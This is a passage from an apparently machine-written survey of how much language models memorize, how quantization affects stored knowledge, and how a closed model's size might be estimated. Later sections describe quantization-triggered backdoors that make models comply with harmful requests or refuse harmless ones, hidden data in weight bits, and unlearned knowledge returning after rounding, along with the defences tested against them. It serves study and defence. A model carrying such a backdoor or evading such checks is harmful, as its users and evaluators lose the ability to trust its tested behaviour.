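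Morris and colleagues describe 3.6 as both a lower and an upper bound. They write that they are "only ever measuring a lower bound" when they report the experiment, but later in the paper they refer to a "clear upper-bound". The plateau supports the second phrase only in the narrow sense that, under this training procedure, adding more random strings did not make the networks store more. Even their formal definition of capacity, which holds the training procedure fixed, requires a maximum over all possible datasets, and they tried only random tokens. It is more accurate to call 3.6 an estimate, as they do in the abstract and in that of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*

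The paper's proven upper bound is much higher than the measured figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Its first proposition shows that a model can't store more information about its data than the entropy of its trained weights. That entropy can't exceed the size of the weights file, which is 110 million bits for the network with 6.86 million parameters. The network stored less than a quarter of that.

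The firm limit on how much a transformer can store per parameter comes from the finite precision of its weights, and theory offers no tighter limit that holds for transformers in general. Basareh and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer can memorize $N$ yes/no labels with a number of parameters that grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, a million labels would need on the order of a thousand parameters. By the counting argument, each parameter would then have to hold around a thousand bits, far more than a 16-bit number can. So the proof doesn't describe models that could be stored in bf16, but it does show that the transformer design itself doesn't limit storage to a few bits per parameter.

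Lossless compression lowers the upper limit only to the roughly 11 bits per weight that *ZipServ* and Tan and colleagues report. It saves space on the exponent, but the seven mantissa bits look random to a compression program, whether they hold information or only noise from training.

Someone who writes to the model file directly can use much of that space. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (Mei and Stamp, 2025) describes earlier work in which researchers overwrote 19 to 27 of the 32 bits in each weight of various trained networks without degrading their performance. The figure of about 3.6 bits comes from ordinary training, so it does not limit how much data could be stored this way.

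At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on random strings would store about 3.2 gigabytes. This prediction assumes that the constant still holds in a model 350 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. The model's file takes 14 gigabytes uncompressed, or about 9.6 gigabytes compressed to 11 bits per weight. Any guaranteed limit on the incompressible information in the weights has to be based on one of these file sizes.

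## Memorizing and generalizing in models trained on real text

Unlike random strings, real text has patterns, such as grammar and common phrases, so a model trained on it can generalize as well as memorize. Morris and colleagues repeated their capacity experiment on web text to see how much of a model's capacity, roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, goes to particular passages and how much to patterns.

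### Subtracting what a reference model can predict

Their method compares the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. The unintended memorization of a passage $x$ is the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\max\{p_{\text{ref}}(x),\ p_{\text{model}}(x)\}}$$

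Suppose encoding a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model. If it takes 150 bits with the trained model, 50 bits count as memorized. If it takes 220, no bits count as memorized, because anyone with both models would use the reference model's shorter code.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and states the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Thirty-one random digits would contain 103 bits, but the trained model's code for these digits is short whether it recalls them or does the multiplication. Whether the answer counts as memorized therefore depends on the reference model. If the reference model can multiply, its code is short too, so the difference in length is close to zero and the answer doesn't count as memorized. If it can't, about 100 bits count as memorized, even if the trained model worked out the answer.

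For the text experiments, Morris and colleagues used two kinds of reference model. One was the same size as the model being measured but was trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call the oracle, was whichever model best predicted the evaluation text, and it could be much larger. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, and was cut into passages of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates again after the cutting, because 1 to 2% of the passages would otherwise have been duplicates.

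Total memorization, measured against the oracle, rose as the training set grew, peaked around the point where the model's capacity was full, and then fell. Morris and colleagues conclude that the model replaces details of individual passages with patterns that many passages share.

The fall is weaker evidence for this than the rise, because the formula can miss memorized bits. Suppose a small model would need 230 bits to encode a passage it had never seen and needs 210 after training on it, while the oracle needs 200. The small model has stored 20 bits about the passage, but the formula gives zero. As training sets grow, small models fall behind the oracle on more passages, so this may explain some of the measured fall.

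### Double descent

Loss on unseen text, measured as the average code length per token, gives separate evidence that the models' behavior changes when capacity runs out. With small training sets, the models learned the training passages almost perfectly, and their loss on other text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity. Once it exceeded that capacity, the loss on other text dropped quickly. This pattern is called double descent because test error falls, rises near the point where a model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again.

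Earlier work had found double descent by comparing the number of examples with the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues instead compared the dataset's size in bits, measured by the reference model's code lengths, with the model's capacity in bits. In their text experiments, the turning point came at about 100,000 passages, depending on the model. This is plausible because, if a 64-token passage takes about 250 bits to encode with a good reference model, 100,000 passages take about 25 million bits, which is what a network with 7 million parameters can store.

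A model with too little room to store each passage separately may have to share information between passages. For instance, a common phrase takes fewer bits if the weights hold it once instead of a thousand times, and the shared copy also helps the model predict new text.

### When small networks generalize with room to spare

If a lack of space were the only reason to generalize, a network with enough room for its training data would memorize it first. Song and Ye tested this on division modulo a prime number $p$. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained small transformers on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half. To answer the test half reliably, a network must have learned something about the rule rather than only memorized the training answers.

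With $p = 113$, the training half has 6,328 questions. If the answers were random labels, they would contain about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter on random labels, which implies that a network needs about 55,000 parameters to memorize the answers. Networks somewhat larger than this have enough capacity to memorize the answers, yet they reached high accuracy on the test half as early as on the training half. Only even larger networks showed grokking, in which a network fits its training data first and begins to generalize later.

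Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. For each network size, they measured how many passes over the data it took to learn the division rule and to memorize an equally large set of random answers. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorization time fell more steeply. According to their fitted curve, random data that takes up 40% of a network's estimated capacity takes about 1,000 passes to memorize, while data that takes up 10% takes about 37. Small networks generalize before they finish memorizing, so the delay appears only in large ones, where memorization finishes first.

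Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which every run began to show grokking (a rank correlation of 0.988), though the predicted sizes were about 48% too large. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would show grokking consistently for primes above about 168. That limit was roughly right, although consistent grokking still occurred at 173, 181 and 191. At 193, 197 and 199, no network size tested showed grokking in all ten runs.

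These are tiny networks learning a task with an exact rule, and the error in the predicted size changed with the training settings. Still, they show that a model can generalize before its capacity is full. Whether it generalizes also depends on which solution training finds first.

### Identifying the average training passage

The balance between memorizing and generalizing affects whether an outsider can work out what a model was trained on. In membership inference, a tester with access to a model guesses whether a given passage was in its training data. Morris and colleagues used the simplest method, guessing yes whenever the model's loss on the passage was below a fixed cutoff. They scored the guesses with the F1 measure, which combines the share of yes guesses that are right with the share of training passages they catch. In their setup, random guessing scores 0.5.

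They fitted a curve to the results from small models. The published formula contains the ratio of capacity to dataset size, which seems to be upside down, since with the published constants it would predict higher scores for larger datasets. The following version, in terms of the number $r$ of training tokens per parameter, reproduces their published predictions:

$$F_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + 1.34\,\sigma(1.13 - 0.52\,r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

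To check the law on larger models, they used it to calculate how much text would give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, then trained two sizes of GPT-2 on those amounts.

| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters | Observed, 125 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.711 | 0.657 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.959 | 0.980 |

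The predictions are good at both ends and 4 to 9 points too high in the middle, where the curve is steepest.

Recent models are trained on far more than 7 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. Even if it used all its capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter for memorization, it would store only 0.12 bits per 64-token passage on average. The loss varies by much more than that between passages, because some are much easier to predict than others.

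A better attack can correct for how hard each passage is. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this by training 128 additional models on random halves of the data and comparing each passage's loss between models that trained on it and models that didn't. They attacked models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass over 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the law of Morris and colleagues predicts a score of 0.50, which is chance. The stronger attack ranked a random training passage above a random unseen one between 55% and 70% of the time. The law therefore describes what a simple loss cutoff can detect, which is less than what can be learned from the weights.

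### Unusual and repeated passages

An average near zero can also hide passages that a model has memorized completely. When Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more text than it could hold, it memorized passages with rare words the most. Although the dataset was mostly English, 17 of the 20 passages the model memorized most contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. Duplicates can't explain this, because the researchers had removed them.

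Repetition has a similar effect on ordinary text. Hayes and colleagues trained a model with two passes over half of a dataset instead of one pass over all of it, keeping the total amount of training the same. The success rate of their attack rose from 62% to 74%. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, between 1 and 256 times each. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens. How well a model memorized a text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the dataset. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training.

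The most extreme example comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and counted the next 50 as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of generating them exactly. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, were extracted. But the extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers got the model to generate nearly the whole book from just the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

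To rule out lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the model's training. In one novel from 2025, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no continuation reached a probability of one in $10^{15}$. So a probability of 0.1% is strong evidence that a model has memorized a passage. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, because a longer prompt may succeed. The extracted passages covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

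Most of the 200 books that Cooper and colleagues tested were hardly memorized. The exceptions were often popular books, which other websites quote and copy. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found the same link with popularity in the Llama 3 models. They also found that further training that changes only a tiny fraction of the weights can restore verbatim recall in a version that its developers had trained not to recite such text.

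A large model can memorize a book using very little of its capacity. By a common estimate, English text contains about 1 bit of information per character, so a novel the length of *The Great Gatsby* contains around 270,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters can store 252 billion bits, so the novel would use about a millionth of its capacity. A tester therefore can't use average memorization to determine whether a model has stored one particular text, especially if someone put that text into the training data many times.

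Membership and extraction also measure different things. Of the 1,000 passages that Hayes and colleagues' attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. But even the passage that was easiest to extract would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to print it.

### Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorization

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates and using more data, but a series of proofs shows that they can't always eliminate it without losing accuracy. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) observes that real data has a long tail of rare types. A collection of bird photographs, for example, may include many species that appear only once. Some of these are common enough in the world to come up again, while others are so rare that they almost certainly won't. A learning algorithm can't tell from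 a single example which kind it has, so it must remember the labels of both to do well on the first.

Feldman also calculates how much accuracy an algorithm loses by not doing so. One example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on). About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their type. With ten possible labels, the best possible algorithm gets about 15% of new cases wrong, and the error rate of an algorithm that doesn't fit those single examples is about 7 percentage points higher.

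The previous result concerns labels, but Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, show that a model may have to store nearly the whole example. In one of their tasks, every source has its own random string of $d$ bits. A training example is the beginning of one such string, cut off at a random point. At test time, the model gets the beginning of the same string, cut off at another random point, and must predict the next bit.

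The proof treats training as a message between two people. Alice has the training example and sends Bob a message, which plays the role of the trained model. Bob then gets his own piece of the string and has to name the bit that follows. Alice doesn't know where Bob's piece will end, so any bit she leaves out could be the one he needs. The bits are random, so he can't work out a missing one from the others. If Bob's error rate is to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for small $\varepsilon$, the message must contain at least

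$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a coin with the given probability of heads. For strings of 1,000 bits and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 430 bits, when the average training example is only about 500 bits long.

Much of what the model stores can be useless for the task. In a second problem from Brown and colleagues, each category has a few fixed features, and the rest are random. One example of a category isn't enough to distinguish the fixed features from the random ones, so an algorithm has to keep information about all of them. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on such data, they could use the classifiers' outputs to reconstruct over 97% of the bits in examples that were the only one from their category.

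A model needs to memorize less when it sees more examples of a category, because they reveal which features matter. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) prove in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* that for one natural type of category, the required memorization falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For the problem with fixed and random features, it falls much faster, by about a factor of four with each additional example. These results apply to different examples of the same category. Repeating a single example adds no information about which features matter, and in practice it makes models memorize more.

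All these proofs use simplified data, and those of Brown and colleagues assume that the categories are independent, which isn't true of language. The proofs also apply only to models whose accuracy is close to the best possible for the amount of data. They fit the finding that passages in rare languages were memorized most, but they don't predict how much a particular language model memorizes.

### A full model can have many abilities

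Memorized examples and general rules are stored in the same weights, but a rule can let a network answer far more questions per bit. Memorizing the 6,328 training divisions modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits and lets a network answer only those questions. If the network learns the rule instead, it can also answer the other 6,328, which would take another 43,000 bits to memorize. For several primes, the smallest networks that did well on both halves had slightly fewer parameters than Song and Ye's estimate for memorizing the training half alone.

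Two models can therefore both be filled to capacity and still differ greatly in what they can do. Measuring unintended memorization doesn't reveal the difference, because the formula subtracts everything that the reference model can also predict. A dangerous ability that the reference model shares would add nothing to the total. Researchers could know that a model was full, and how many of its bits were memorized text, without knowing what abilities it has.

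## How much stored information survives quantization

Quantization shrinks a finished model by rounding its weights to a coarser set of values, which take fewer bits to store. It is the usual way to get an open model to run on an ordinary computer. It also helps explain why experiments measure only 2 to 4 bits of stored information per parameter when each weight takes up 16 bits in the file. If a model can still reproduce the same facts after quantization halves its file, the discarded digits can't have been needed for those facts.

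### Rounding four weights

A simple 8-bit method replaces the weights 0.1270, −0.0500, 0.0237 and 0.0032 with whole numbers between −127 and 127. The largest weight becomes 127, so the step between neighbouring values is 0.127/127, or 0.001. The file stores the whole numbers and one copy of the step, and the computer multiplies each whole number by the step to get an approximate weight back. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run only from −7 to 7, so the step grows to 0.127/7, or about 0.0181.

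| 16-bit weight | 8-bit code | Restored weight | 4-bit code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1270 | 127 | 0.127 | 7 | 0.1270 |
| −0.0500 | −50 | −0.050 | −3 | −0.0544 |
| 0.0237 | 24 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.0181 |
| 0.0032 | 3 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes no weight by more than 0.0005, while at 4 bits a weight can change by up to 0.009, and the smallest one rounds to zero. Practical methods compute a separate step size for each small group of weights. GPTQ, one of the most widely used, also adjusts the remaining weights as it goes to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

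### Capacity at each precision

The networks Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies still stored 2 bits of information per parameter after rounding to 8 bits (int8), but only 0.7 after rounding to 4 bits (int4) with GPTQ. The stored facts therefore amount to 12.5% of the 16-bit file, 25% of the 8-bit file and 17.5% of the 4-bit file.

Adding precision makes little difference either. Morris and colleagues trained the networks in their random-string experiment in both bf16 and the 32-bit format fp32. Both formats use eight bits for the exponent, so fp32's 16 extra bits all go to finer digits. Capacity was higher in fp32 for all 16 networks, but the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

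Measured capacity at int4 can fall well below 0.7 bits per parameter. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar applied GPTQ to a biography network with 27 million parameters, its capacity fell from 1.72 bits per parameter to 0.14. At 3 bits, every rounding method they tried scored zero. Like the other capacity figures, these are lower bounds, so a rounded network could still hold information that its output no longer reflects.

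Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that a good 4-bit model would need its weights rounded during training as well as after it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this by rounding throughout training, so that the networks learned to work with coarse values. Their lowest precision was ternary, where each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a shared step and can hold at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

| Precision | Best result from rounding after training | Rounding during training |
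|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1.71 bits per parameter | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0 | 0.41 |

Even the networks that trained with coarse weights stored facts amounting to less than a third of their file size.

### Models with ternary weights from the start

Microsoft researchers popularized ternary training in 2024 with *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*. They reported that their models with about 3 billion parameters or more matched ordinary ones in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. But perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which don't state rare facts, so a model could lose some of those facts with little change in perplexity.

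Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that perplexity can understate a large difference in measured capacity. With the usual training schedule, their 27-million-parameter ternary network had 1.6 times the perplexity of its full-precision counterpart but only an eleventh of the capacity. During training, the networks first gained capacity and then lost most of it.

Much of this collapse may not be a loss of facts. The collapsed networks still predicted people's names, birth days and birth years as well as before. The whole increase in code length came from the birth month, which the networks had never learned to predict. The weights for the month tokens had grown without limit, so the networks made wrong guesses with near certainty. The very large code lengths of these guesses cancelled out the bits saved on other attributes. Morris and colleagues' measurement method showed no drop.

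The collapse depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The usual schedule lowers it gradually throughout training. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar lowered it only during the last tenth, ternary networks kept about a quarter of full-precision capacity at all three sizes they tested. Their largest network had only 47 million parameters, so this doesn't contradict the Microsoft result. But it does show that one can't infer from perplexity how many facts a low-precision model holds.

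### Why longer training makes rounding more costly

Commercial models train on far more text than these experiments use, and that makes them more sensitive to rounding. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) measured the effect in Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many stages of training. The increase in loss caused by rounding grew with the number of training tokens $D$ roughly as

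$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx b\,D^{0.53},$$

where $b$ is a fitted constant. Ten times as much training text therefore makes the damage about 3.4 times as large. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found the same trend and concluded that additional training data can eventually make the rounded model worse. Rounding during training doesn't remove the problem: *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error of 4-bit models still grew with the number of tokens.

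The damage a model suffers from rounding is a poor gauge of how much it has stored. Longer training may increase the damage by packing more information into small differences between weights, which rounding erases, but the training schedule matters too. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite a 2026 study by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues in which rounding error rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall, even while the model's loss kept improving. Two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens could therefore suffer different damage.

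### Rare facts and common skills

Most abilities of mid-sized and large models survive 4-bit quantization. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that the 4-bit versions largely kept their scores in mathematics and programming. Knowledge of specific people and characters held up slightly less well than broad academic knowledge.

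Small models lose much more rare knowledge when quantized below 4 bits. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67% of the definitions they had gotten right at their original precision. Most models above 3 billion parameters lost few. All eight small models also tested on common words lost more on the rare words, though in two of them the difference could have been chance.

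The small models often kept using words they could no longer define. Before rounding, one model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, but still wrote about deciding to "take a dirge through Europe". A test that only checks for fluent text would miss this loss.

Evidence from larger models complicates the idea that rare knowledge is lost first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on facts about more and less popular subjects. After compression, the models were still most accurate on popular subjects, but they had lost a larger share of their correct answers there than on obscure ones. The difference was small with 4-bit rounding, and a second set of questions gave a less consistent pattern. Some of the few correct answers about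 obscure subjects may have been easy guesses, which rounding wouldn't affect.

Wu and colleagues also found that mild compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, made 22 to 35% of previously correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, which implies that the compressed models also got some questions right that the originals had missed. A quantized model can therefore score about the same as the original while answering a noticeably different set of questions correctly.

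Rounding can therefore cost a model some of its knowledge but leave its programming ability almost intact.

### High entropy without stored knowledge

Lossless compression measures how unpredictable the digits of a model's weights are. The roughly 11 bits per weight that remain after compression don't measure how much the model has learned, since random numbers compress almost as badly.

Measured by entropy, a trained language model's weights look almost exactly like random noise. In *LCT*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) calculated that random numbers from a bell curve, stored in bf16, have 10.46 bits of entropy each, of which the exponent accounts for 2.55. In the main groups of weights in the trained model Nemotron-H-8B, the exponent accounts for 2.58 to 2.70 bits. The seven finer binary digits also look random in trained models, with 6.97 bits of entropy according to *NeuralZip* (2026).

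*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) cites both a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter and a weight entropy of 10 to 12 bits. A compression program can't remove the other 6 to 8 bits, but training hasn't used them to store anything measurable. Quantization removes many of them, but Tan and colleagues found that two common formats for quantized models still take 1.1 to 1.3 times as much space as their entropy requires.

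### Room for someone who sets the weights directly

These low-order digits hardly affect a model's normal behaviour, so someone with access to the file can choose them freely. In the worked example, the third weight, 0.0237, has the 8-bit code 24. Neighbouring bf16 numbers of that size are about 0.00012 apart, so eight of them share this code. Choosing among the eight could store 3 bits in that weight without changing the 8-bit version of the model. About 200 bf16 numbers share the weight's 4-bit code, so the same method could store more than 7 bits without changing the 4-bit version.

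Capacity experiments don't detect a message stored this way, because reading it requires a separate program. The message could be a stolen document or a piece of software, but the network couldn't use it in its predictions.

Rounding is a safeguard against such messages. Converting the weight to 8 bits erases the 3 bits, because all eight choices round to the same code. Rounding also lowers the maximum amount of information the file can hold. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that maximum falls from 112 billion bits in bf16 to about 28 billion at 4 bits per weight.

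### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

The same loss of detail can undo safety work. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous information. Developers usually want to leave everything else intact, so they keep the changes to the weights small. If unlearning moves the third weight from 0.0237 to 0.0210, its 8-bit code changes from 24 to 21, so most of the change survives. At 4 bits, both values have the code 1, so the change disappears.

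In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization can restore knowledge a model was supposed to have unlearned. They tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit quantization, the figure rose to 83%.

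The full-precision weights already contained this knowledge, but the unlearned model's answers didn't show it. Rounding takes only a short, publicly available program, which added no information about the forgotten material. Testers who question only the full-precision model can therefore underestimate what someone could extract from its weights.

### Behaviour that appears only after rounding

Attackers can exploit the difference between a model's full-precision and quantized versions. Researchers have altered models so that they behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes them. Quantization itself triggers the bad behaviour, so it can appear in response to ordinary requests, without a trigger in the prompt.

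*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested three attacks of this type on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. After rounding, the models inserted a brand name into their answers, refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, depending on the attacker's goal. One altered version of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 15% of harmful requests at full precision and 88% after rounding.

Several defences appeared in 2026. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) proposed QVec, which measures how rounding shifts each weight, moves the original weights a little in the opposite direction and then rounds them again. QuantGuard uses optimization to choose whether each weight rounds up or down. ReQOR, from Seo and colleagues, runs 50 harmless prompts and compares what each part of the network computes before and after rounding. It then adds a correction that restores the original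 computation where the two differ most.

The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared with each defence. The first column of results is for the attack on Qwen2.5-3B described above, and the second is an average for a newer attack that works differently. The last column gives the change in the rounded Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, averaged over the three earlier attacks.

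| Defence | Earlier attack | Newer attack | MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 68% | 0 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 0.2% | 59% | −0.5 |
| QVec | 0% | 66% | −5.6 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 69% | +0.4 |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0% | 0.3% | +3.0 |
| ReQOR, compact correction | 2.4% | 6.9% | +1.7 |

Most of these defences stopped the earlier attack. Even random noise worked at the right strength, but with a tenth as much noise, the model still complied with a third of the harmful requests. The newer attack defeated every defence in the table except ReQOR. QVec might have done better with tuning, since Seo and colleagues used one fixed setting for it in every test, whereas Yang and colleagues search for the best setting for each model.

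ReQOR's full correction increased the average size of the rounded models from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, which uses up much of the space that rounding saves. The compact correction needed only about 0.1 gigabytes. Both use the full-precision model as a trusted reference, so they would restore any backdoor that is already active there. Seo and colleagues didn't test attackers who know about the defence and try to evade it on harmless prompts.

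The defences described by Yang and colleagues and by Seo and colleagues both assume that the defender does the rounding. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the attacker supplies the rounding software or someone trains the model extensively after rounding. But many users download models that are already rounded, often from a third party. Singh and colleagues counted more than 200,000 such versions in one popular format on the sharing site Hugging Face.

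### Testing the file that people use

A developer's results for the full-precision model don't carry over to quantized builds. Singh and colleagues found that versions of the same model from two providers could differ in how many definitions they lost. Perplexity wasn't a reliable substitute for testing the definitions directly. Quantization increased perplexity by 45% and 48% in two models, but one lost 4% of its definitions and the other lost 44%.

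Even a model quantized to 4 bits per weight has ample room to store a planted behaviour or knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Evaluators should therefore repeat both the capability and the safety tests on each quantized version that people will run.

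## Estimating a closed model's size from the rare facts it knows

Testers need a model's parameter count to calculate how much it could hold. Meta publishes the count for its Llama models, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep it secret for their leading models. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tries to estimate it from the facts a model knows. If every fact takes bits to store and a parameter holds only 2 to 4 bits, a model that knows many facts must have many parameters.

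Taken literally, this argument gives a tiny minimum size. Li scores models on 1,311 questions. At about 9 bits per answer, a perfect score would show that the weights hold about 12,000 bits, which would fit in 6,000 parameters at 2 bits each. The questions must therefore represent a vast number of equally obscure facts that nobody has counted. Li avoids having to count them by testing models of known size and measuring how their scores rise with the number of parameters, which gives a statistical estimate rather than a bound.

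### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li started with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers. Six "landmark" models of increasing ability define the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds questions that all six get wrong.

| Tier | First landmark to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway |
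| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan |
| 7 | None | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies |

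GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. About 82% of its candidates were in the two easiest tiers, even with a prompt for harder ones, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it hasn't learned. Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata and from databases of scientific publications. For full credit on a question from the publication databases, a model must name a computer scientist's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person's work. A model that gets only the area right earns half a point, because it could have guessed the area.

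Li removed questions whose answers a model could calculate, and questions about machine-learning researchers, who are overrepresented in training data. He also removed about 15% of candidates because a smaller landmark model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually means the question is ambiguous. A later automatic check found 89 more defective questions, most of them about people or places that share a name with others. Removing these left 1,311 questions.

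SmolLM2-360M, a model with 362 million parameters, scored 18% on the hardest tier, almost as much as GPT-5.5, which scored 20%. Li acknowledges that lucky guesses account for part of the scores on this tier and that nine of its questions are too easy for it.

### From a score to a parameter count

A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

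$$\text{score} = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.91, meaning that size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. The straight line is partly a product of the test's design. Each of the first five landmarks is 4 to 15 times as large as the one before, so multiplying a model's size by a factor in that range brings roughly one more tier within reach.

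Solving for $N$ turns a score into an estimate of size:

$$N = 10^{(\text{score} - 0.242)/0.159}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 leaves 0.584, and dividing that by 0.159 gives 3.67. Ten to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Because the score is in the exponent, one more percentage point, or about 13 more right answers, raises the estimate by 16%. To measure the precision, Li removed one open model at a time, refitted the line and predicted the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The true size should be within a factor of about 3.2 of the estimate 90% of the time. Li had already excluded models that refused an abnormal number of questions or that later training had damaged, so the error for an arbitrary model could be larger.

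| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

The newest model in this table is Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI lists as released on June 9, 2026. The estimates don't cover newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which appear in the rankings of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for professional tasks.

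The largest calibration model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the top two estimates are extrapolations, and a slightly different line would change them a lot. The instructions for the software, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), give a line with a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218, which would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 trillion parameters to 12 trillion.

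For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Li found that the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number active per token, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results for such models. A rare-fact score is therefore better evidence of a model's total size than of how much computation each answer takes.

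### How the scoring rule changes the estimates

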